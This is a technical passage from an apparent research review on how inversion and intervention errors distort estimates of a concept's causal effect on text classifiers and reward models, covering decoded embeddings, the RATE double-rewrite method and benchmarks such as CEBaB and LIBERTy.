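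But the descriptions contain more than quotes from the text. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essayist's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few hidden states than from the text itself, under almost all of 32 prompt wordings. The clues were still in the text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Gender is a similar attribute, so a verbalizer might also pick up subtle signs of it that a pronoun count would miss.

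The paper also describes a short final phase of training, meant to reduce false claims, in which an LLM judge rewarded accurate claims about the text. Accuracy on ordinary states improved substantially, but the NLA became less likely to name a concept that researchers had added to the state, possibly because this training rewards descriptions that fit the source text, whereas an edited state is supposed to differ from it.

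Anyone using an NLA on edited states should test it on edits with known effects and generate several descriptions of both h and h′. If "family law" appears in most descriptions of h′ but almost none of h, the edit probably changed more than gender. If it appears equally often in both, the edit is unlikely to be the cause.

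## How much does inversion error distort estimates of a concept's effect, and can it be corrected?

A description of an edited state can help a reader see what the edit did, but a profession classifier takes a biography as input. If the inverter also drops the name of a hospital or makes the wording blander, the classifier may react to those changes as well as to the change of gender, and the estimate of gender's effect will then include both reactions.

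Nobody appears to have measured how much inversion error distorts estimates from edited and decoded text. But simple algebra shows where the distortion comes from and which comparisons remove it.

### Splitting the estimate into parts

Let m be the classifier's output, say the probability it gives to "nurse", and let h* = enc(s*) be the vector of the ideal counterfactual text. The naive estimate is m(D(h′)) − m(s), and it equals the sum of three differences:

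m(s*) − m(s), the true effect

\+ m(D(h*)) − m(s*), the inversion error

\+ m(D(h′)) − m(D(h*)), the intervention error

The terms m(s*) and m(D(h*)) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The same holds for averages over many texts.

The intervention error is measured here by comparing two decoded texts, so it also includes any additional inaccuracy in decoding unnatural vectors. The inversion and intervention errors can each be positive or negative, so they can cancel and leave a naive estimate close to the truth by luck.

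Saillenfest has the four kinds of text this calculation needs: original biographies, rule-based references, the "True CFR" texts decoded from the references' vectors, and texts decoded after an edit. The paper doesn't report the calculation, but running a profession classifier on these texts would give all three terms, with the rule-based references standing in for s*.

Now replace the original text with the reconstruction baseline:

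m(D(h′)) − m(D(h)) = true effect + intervention error + {[m(D(h*)) − m(s*)] − [m(D(h)) − m(s)]}

The part in braces is the shift that decoding causes in the counterfactual minus the shift it causes in the original. If the two shifts are equal on average, inversion error disappears from the estimate, but the intervention error remains. The inverter can be quite inaccurate, as long as its mistakes affect m equally for both values of the concept.

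### A worked example

Suppose an edit is meant to turn men's biographies into women's, and it succeeds on 65% of them. The numbers in this example are invented, although 65% is also the share of gendered words that Saillenfest's linear optimal transport got right.

| Text | Average probability of "nurse" |
|---|---|
| Original, s | 0.20 |
| Ideal counterfactual, s* | 0.30 |
| Reconstruction, D(h) | 0.15 |
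| Ideal counterfactual after encoding and decoding, D(h*) | 0.25 |
| Decoded text where the edit succeeded | 0.25 |
| Decoded text where the edit failed | 0.15 |

The true effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Decoding lowers the probability by 0.05 for both genders, perhaps because the inverter loses clinical terms. The average over all the edited texts is 0.65 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.15 = 0.215.

The naive estimate is therefore 0.215 − 0.20 = 0.015, so gender would appear to hardly matter to this classifier. This estimate is the sum of the three parts, 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.035. If the decoding shift were −0.07 instead of −0.05, the estimate would have the wrong sign. Subtracting the reconstruction baseline instead gives 0.215 − 0.15 = 0.065, which has no inversion error but is still too small because of the failed edits.

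Dividing 0.065 by the success rate of 0.65 recovers 0.10. Statisticians make a similar correction in drug trials where some patients never take the drug. It works here because the example meets several conditions that real edits may not:

- *Failed edits change nothing that the classifier reacts to.* The biography of Naomi, the nurse, kept "she" but gained a degree in cardiology. If failed edits in the example raised the probability of "nurse" by 0.04, the corrected figure would be 0.12.
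- *Successful edits change only gender and what follows from it.* If they also added nursing credentials worth another 0.04, the result would be 0.14.
- *Success is unrelated to the size of the effect.* Suppose the edit succeeds mostly on biographies where gender matters less to the classifier, with an average effect of 0.06. The division then returns 0.06, which is right for those biographies but not for the whole group.
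- *Each edit either succeeds or fails.* "He received her BA" does neither, so a word count like Saillenfest's 65% can't simply go into this formula.

The decoding shift must also be the same for both genders, but it can differ when the output is measured as a probability. Suppose decoding lowers the classifier's log-odds for "nurse" by the same amount in every text. A shift that lowers a probability of 0.20 to 0.15 would lower 0.30 to about 0.23, so even if every edit succeeded, the baseline-corrected effect would be 0.08 instead of 0.10. Comparing log-odds instead of probabilities would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help if the inverter decodes women's biographies worse than men's.

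### What the biography classifiers can tell us

When Avitan and colleagues trained their occupation classifier on reconstructions instead of originals, its accuracy fell from 86.42% to 81.52%. This drop is the closest published figure to the size of the distortion caused by inversion error.

But this training result doesn't measure the bias in a concept effect, because it compares two classifiers, whereas a concept effect compares one fixed classifier's outputs on two texts. Accuracy also doesn't show whether decoding raises or lowers the estimated effect. Decoding could reduce accuracy by making the occupation less clear in every biography, yet leave the average difference between men and women unchanged. Or it could raise the probability of "nurse" only for women and hardly affect accuracy. Measuring the bias would require running the same classifier on s, s*, D(h) and D(h*).

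### Rewriting twice

Texts that an LLM rewrites directly have a similar problem, but there is a correction for it. Reward models, for example, score LLM responses, and developers use the scores to train LLMs towards responses that people prefer. To test how an attribute such as sentiment affects the score, one can ask an LLM to change only that attribute of a response and then compare the scores. But the LLM may also fix typos or tidy the formatting, which could affect the score too.

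Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice. Write R for the reward and Re(y, w) for a version of the response y in which the LLM has set the attribute to w, which is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not. The error of a single rewrite is

R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w))

where y(w) is the perfect counterfactual. Nobody has y(w), so nobody can measure this error directly. RATE (short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) tries to cancel it instead. For a response that has the attribute, it removes the attribute, puts it back, and compares the two rewrites:

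R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response without the attribute, it adds the attribute and then removes it:

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average of the first difference estimates the effect among responses that have the attribute, and the average of the second estimates it among those that don't. Averaging these two estimates, weighted by group size, gives the overall effect. The LLM has now written both texts in each comparison, so if it always fixes typos, both have correct spelling.

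Reber and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute W, the features Z that rewriting never changes, and the features ξ that it may change. The first assumption is that the rewritten ξ comes from a distribution that doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The LLM must not, for example, fix more typos when making a review negative than when making it positive. The proof also relies on the second rewrite having the same distribution of ξ as the first. The other assumption is that the reward is a sum:

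R = (a part that depends on W and Z) + (a part that depends on ξ)

This means fixing a typo must add the same amount to a positive review's reward as to a negative review's.

Under these assumptions, the part of the reward that depends on ξ has the same expected value in both rewrites, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves the change in the part that depends on W and Z, which is the true effect. If the reward is also bounded, the responses are an independent random sample, and both values of the attribute occur, the estimate is unbiased and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many responses would halve it.

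Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions and say that the theorem shows only that the method can work in some situations. Experiments are needed to determine whether it works on real text.

### Tests where the answer is known

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on its reward. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o rewrote the reviews. They report the rewards for two of these reviews.

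| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

For the first review, comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, because GPT-4o fixed the typos in the first rewrite and they stayed fixed in the second. In the second review, GPT-4o changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "my ex-girlfriend" in the second. The breakup is unrelated to vowels, but it appears in both rewrites, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

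Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and a naive comparison of reviews with and without an initial vowel both became more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They sampled film reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with sentiment, from no relation to every positive review being long and every negative one short. (The text gives the sample size as 9,374, but the counts in the appendix add up to about 9,148.) As the correlation grew, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly moved. In a third test, on 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, they varied the correlation between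 helpfulness and complexity. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates of the effect of helpfulness, and RATE's varied less.

These tests show that RATE can remove a large bias caused by an off-target change that the rewriter makes consistently. They are an easy case for the method, though, because LLMs correct spelling about as consistently as they make any change.

### Results on real reward models

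On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The developers of one model had tried to remove that preference, and the improvement was smaller when measured with RATE than with the naive method. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for RATE cost only about $60.

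The paper shows most effect sizes only in charts, but its appendix lists rewards for randomly chosen examples. Eight of these are answers from a set of Reddit explanations that GPT-4o made longer or shorter. A new calculation from their rewards gives an average length effect of 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap is consistent with the paper's claim that the second rewrite matters.

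The same examples suggest that the second rewrite may sometimes correct too much. In one answer, the first rewrite expanded "Smaller form factors available" into a full explanation of why small drives suit compact devices, and GPT-4o kept much of that explanation when it shortened the answer again. If many answers stay long, RATE compares long answers with fairly long ones and underestimates the effect of length.

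Lost information is a bigger problem. One response summarized a conversation about treatments for anxiety, and GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this helpful again, GPT-4o only offered to answer questions about pills. The reward was 0.164 for the original, 0.047 for the first rewrite and 0.040 for the second. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.117 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, and −0.007 if it is compared with the second rewrite. The second estimate is clearly wrong for this response, because the shortened text lacked the information GPT-4o needed to restore the original.

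### Decoding twice

An inverter also makes mistakes of its own in every text, so it seems natural to adapt RATE to edited vectors. Let f be the edit from men to women and g the edit from women to men. For a man's biography s, the steps are:

1. Encode s, apply f, and decode the result into s₁, which should describe a woman.
2. Encode s₁, apply g, and decode the result into s₂, which should describe a man again.
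3. Estimate the effect as the average of m(s₁) − m(s₂).

For women's biographies, the edits go in the opposite order and the subtraction is reversed.

This comparison is closely related to the reconstruction baseline. For the mean difference, MiMiC and MUtE*, g undoes f, apart from small numerical differences. Applying g directly to h′ therefore gives back h, and decoding h gives the reconstruction. Double decoding differs only in that it turns h′ into text and encodes that text again before applying g.

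Double decoding has one advantage over subtracting the reconstruction, which is that s₁ and s₂ both come from edited vectors. The reconstruction comes from the vector of a real text, while an edited vector may match no text at all. If the inverter writes vaguer biographies for unusual vectors, subtracting the reconstruction won't remove that vagueness, but comparing s₁ with s₂ might.

But there are several reasons to expect RATE's assumptions to fail here, and they can be put in terms of the earlier example.

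RATE assumes that every rewrite changes the attribute. GPT-4o can nearly always turn a negative review positive, but only 65% of the invented edits succeed. If 65% of the edits back to male also succeed, and the biographies that stayed male the first time remain male, then 65% of the s₁ texts and about 23% of the s₂ texts describe women. The difference is 42%, or 0.65², so the estimate falls to 0.042, which is further from the true effect of 0.10 than the 0.065 from the ordinary reconstruction baseline. Keeping only the biographies that changed gender both times would avoid this, but it would discard more than half of them and probably favour those that are easiest to decode.

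Errors may also build up, because s₂ has been through the inverter twice and s₁ only once. If the second decoding lowers the probability of "nurse" by a further 0.03, then even with perfect edits the estimate is 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13. The second decoding can't restore details that the first one lost, just as GPT-4o couldn't recover the treatments for anxiety. But the inverter's own output might be unusually easy to decode, in which case the second pass would do little harm. Decoding an unedited biography twice and comparing m after each pass would show which is the case.

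Other content can also change along with gender. If f adds nursing credentials to a physician's biography and g removes them, the change depends on the direction of the edit, which violates the first assumption. Double decoding would then count the credentials as part of the effect of gender.

The additivity assumption is doubtful too. A classifier may rely more on a pronoun when the rest of the biography contains little information about the person's work. If decoding removes the name of a hospital, changing "he" to "she" could have a larger effect than in the original biography, and subtracting the classifier's outputs on decoded texts would not reveal this.

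Finally, double decoding can't be used with LEACE, which has no reverse edit.

Simple checks would reveal some of these failures. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines two for edited images. *Composition* is the error after an edit that should change nothing, the counterpart of the reconstruction baseline. *Reversibility* is the error after changing an attribute and changing it back. Both measure the difference from the original pixels. For biographies, it would make more sense to compare m(s₂) with m(s), much as Reber and colleagues compared rewards before and after two rewrites and found that they had shifted. An edit that does nothing passes both checks easily, so one also has to confirm that s₁ has the new gender.

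### A causal estimate that already uses vec2text

No published study seems to have corrected an estimate by decoding edited vectors twice. The closest work, *Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses vec2text as part of a causal estimate but doesn't correct for vec2text's errors.

They ask whether one event in a short story caused a later one. Their method looks for other stories that begin similarly but lack the possible cause. It encodes the beginnings with ada-002 and finds the weighted combination that comes closest to the beginning of the original story. It then applies the same weights to the vectors of the other stories' endings:

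o = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w_Jo_J

Vec2text decodes o into an ending in which the earlier event didn't happen. GPT-3.5 checks whether the later event still occurs in that ending. If it does, the earlier event probably wasn't the cause.

The decoded endings can be very rough. In the paper's example, the parents of a little mouse drink coffee, and "the child felt better". GPT-3.5 matches this with a narrator who "felt much better" after finishing something. Wang and colleagues wrote the prompt to encourage GPT-3.5 to fill in gaps, and they say its tendency to invent things helps here because people sometimes can't understand the decoded text.

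The method beat GPT-4 and earlier methods by at least 9% in relative terms on a set of difficult stories, so the decoded text evidently carried some useful information. But a judge that fills in gaps in the text can hide inversion errors as well as repair them. Decoding the vectors of real endings and counting how often GPT-3.5's answer changes from the original would be a useful control. The same control would be useful when an LLM replaces the classifier m.

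### Adjusting for other changes in the text

Another option is to accept that the new texts differ in several ways and adjust for the differences statistically. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) do this for continued generation in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They steer a model with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The steered model writes comments that vary in, for example, one aspect of civility, and researchers can measure how readers respond. Steering also changes other aspects of the comments, so the analysis controls for an embedding of each comment.

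Controlling for a good embedding is difficult because the embedding also records the feature that the researchers changed, so it predicts almost perfectly which comments they steered. The statistical comparison needs steered and unsteered comments that are otherwise alike, and this control leaves none. A weaker embedding would leave some, but it would miss some of the other changes.

Feldman and colleagues therefore measure how strongly each comment expresses the target feature and remove that information from the embedding before using it as a control. In simulations with known effects, this gave consistently better estimates than controlling for the full embedding.

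For decoded biographies, the same approach could adjust for chance differences in length or topic. It is less promising for professions that change along with gender. If the removal step is linear, it removes from the embedding the part of profession that varies with gender, so the adjusted comparison cannot correct for that part.

### Skipping the decoder

If m can take enc's vectors as input, we can estimate the concept's effect without decoding, as the average of m(h′) − m(h). The only error in this estimate is m(h′) − m(h*), which comes from the edit, not from inversion.

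Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) tested this in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, using logistic regression classifiers on BERT vectors. Their edit splits each vector into a part that linearly predicts the concept and a remainder. It keeps the remainder and replaces the other part with what a regression predicts for texts with the target value of the concept and the same remainder.

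The dataset contains 40,000 two-sentence texts, made by filling templates with first names, pronouns and words for moods. The true counterfactuals are easy to make by filling the same template with a different name and pronoun. The table shows how much changing gender or race affected a mood classifier, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in its five probabilities. In the biased training data, one gender or race accounted for 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others.

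| Concept | Training data | Effect from true counterfactuals | Effect from edited vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender | Biased | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Biased | 0.192 | 0.211 |

For the biased classifiers, the edited vectors overestimate the effect by 24% for gender and 10% for race, but for the balanced ones they underestimate it by about 90%. This is probably partly due to the measure. Replacing "Jake" with "Heidi" changes a BERT vector in many small ways that have little to do with gender, and averaging absolute changes adds these up instead of letting them cancel. The edit produces few such changes because it leaves most of the vector unchanged. The estimates might have agreed much better with a signed average.

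Lemberger and Saillenfest also report that when the classifier is biased, estimated individual effects correlate strongly with the true ones for most texts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compute the correlation on the texts for which the classifier's outputs on the edited vector and the true counterfactual agree best.

They also used the human-edited restaurant reviews from CEBaB. This table shows the average change in the predicted star rating when one aspect of a review goes from negative to positive.

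| Aspect | Human-edited reviews | Edited vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest call the two sets of effects well aligned. The edited vectors rank the four aspects correctly but overestimate the effect of service by nearly half. Estimates for individual reviews were considerably worse, so intervention error can be large even without a decoder. With a BERT trained for the rating task, the average distance of these estimates from the reference was 0.71, compared with 0.81 for a method that uses a similar real review as the counterfactual and 0.93 for random guesses.

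On the biographies, the method found eight of the ten occupation pairs that an earlier study had identified by swapping gendered words. For example, of the men's biographies that the classifier correctly labelled "interior designer" after the vector was edited to female, 38% had been labelled "architect" before.

This approach works for a classifier trained on top of the encoder whose vectors were edited, but not for one built on a different encoder or for a closed commercial model. The estimate also depends on m's output for a vector that might not correspond to any text. Lemberger and Saillenfest consider this an advantage because they can study counterfactuals that would make no sense as text. But with a linear classifier and the mean-difference edit, every biography gets the same change in log-odds, so the method can't show that gender matters more for some people than for others.

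Even researchers who need decoded text for another model could use this approach to check their inverter. They could train a simple profession classifier on GTR vectors and compare two estimates of the effect of the same edit:

m(h′) − m(h), without decoding

m(enc(D(h′))) − m(enc(D(h))), after decoding and encoding again

Any difference between them comes from decoding, and nobody has to write a reference text. The check detects only errors that change this classifier's output, so the errors it misses could still affect a second classifier that is more sensitive to style.

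Researchers can also pair texts with vectors exactly, without an inverter. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a language model generate texts with no randomness and records the internal representation that produced each one. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) extends this to existing texts by telling a model to repeat them, and reports that models do so word for word. The researchers then use the representations to adjust for other differences between texts that have a feature and texts that don't. This method compares different texts, so it doesn't show how any one of them would have read with the feature changed.

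### Counterfactuals that people or LLMs write

A counterfactual written by a person or an LLM works with any classifier, and it can also serve as the reference s* for testing an inverter. Writing one is possible whenever the writer can make the change and someone can pay for it, but it is hard to tell whether the writer produced the right counterfactual.

Lemberger and Saillenfest call biographies flawed when only their gender words are swapped, because other features that correlate with gender stay the same. This is partly an advantage for someone who wants to hold occupation fixed.

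Toker and colleagues raise a similar concern about CEBaB. Its human editors changed one aspect of a finished review, and the result may differ from what the reviewer would have written if the meal had been different. In LIBERTy, their successor to CEBaB, changing one concept may change others in the causal model before GPT-4o writes the new text with the same author persona and outline. In the causal model for one of the three datasets, which consists of job applicants' personal statements, gender influences education and work experience. Changing an applicant's gender may therefore also change their education, whereas a human editor would probably have changed only the words that indicate gender.

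The choice of reference changes which method looks best. *Matching*, which uses the most similar existing text with the other concept value, gave worse estimates than LLM-written counterfactuals on CEBaB but better ones on LIBERTy. The table shows the average distance between estimated and reference effects for single texts, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | All three datasets | Disease detection only |
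|---|---|---|
| Matching, with an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Counterfactuals written by an LLM | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LEACE, applied inside the classifier | – | 0.65 |

Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on disease detection, where erasing a symptom means the patient doesn't have it. There, LEACE did about as well as the LLM-written texts, although its average leaves out GPT-4o, whose hidden states aren't available.

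Toker and colleagues suggest that LLMs did well on CEBaB because they imitate the way people edit short texts, and people edited CEBaB's reference texts. If so, that is also a reason not to treat an LLM's rewrite as the truth when testing an inverter. LIBERTy's references are limited too, because GPT-4o wrote them and the causal models are simplified. They are correct for the artificial world that produced the texts, and matching may have an advantage because its candidates come from that same world.

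No one has yet used either benchmark to test decoded vectors. LIBERTy's job applicants resemble the people in the biographies, and gender is one of its concepts, but its statements average 313 words, far beyond the 64 tokens that Avitan and colleagues' inverter was built for. CEBaB's short reviews would be easier to start with. One could edit a review's vector from bad service to good, decode it, and use the human-edited review as s* to calculate inversion error and intervention error separately.
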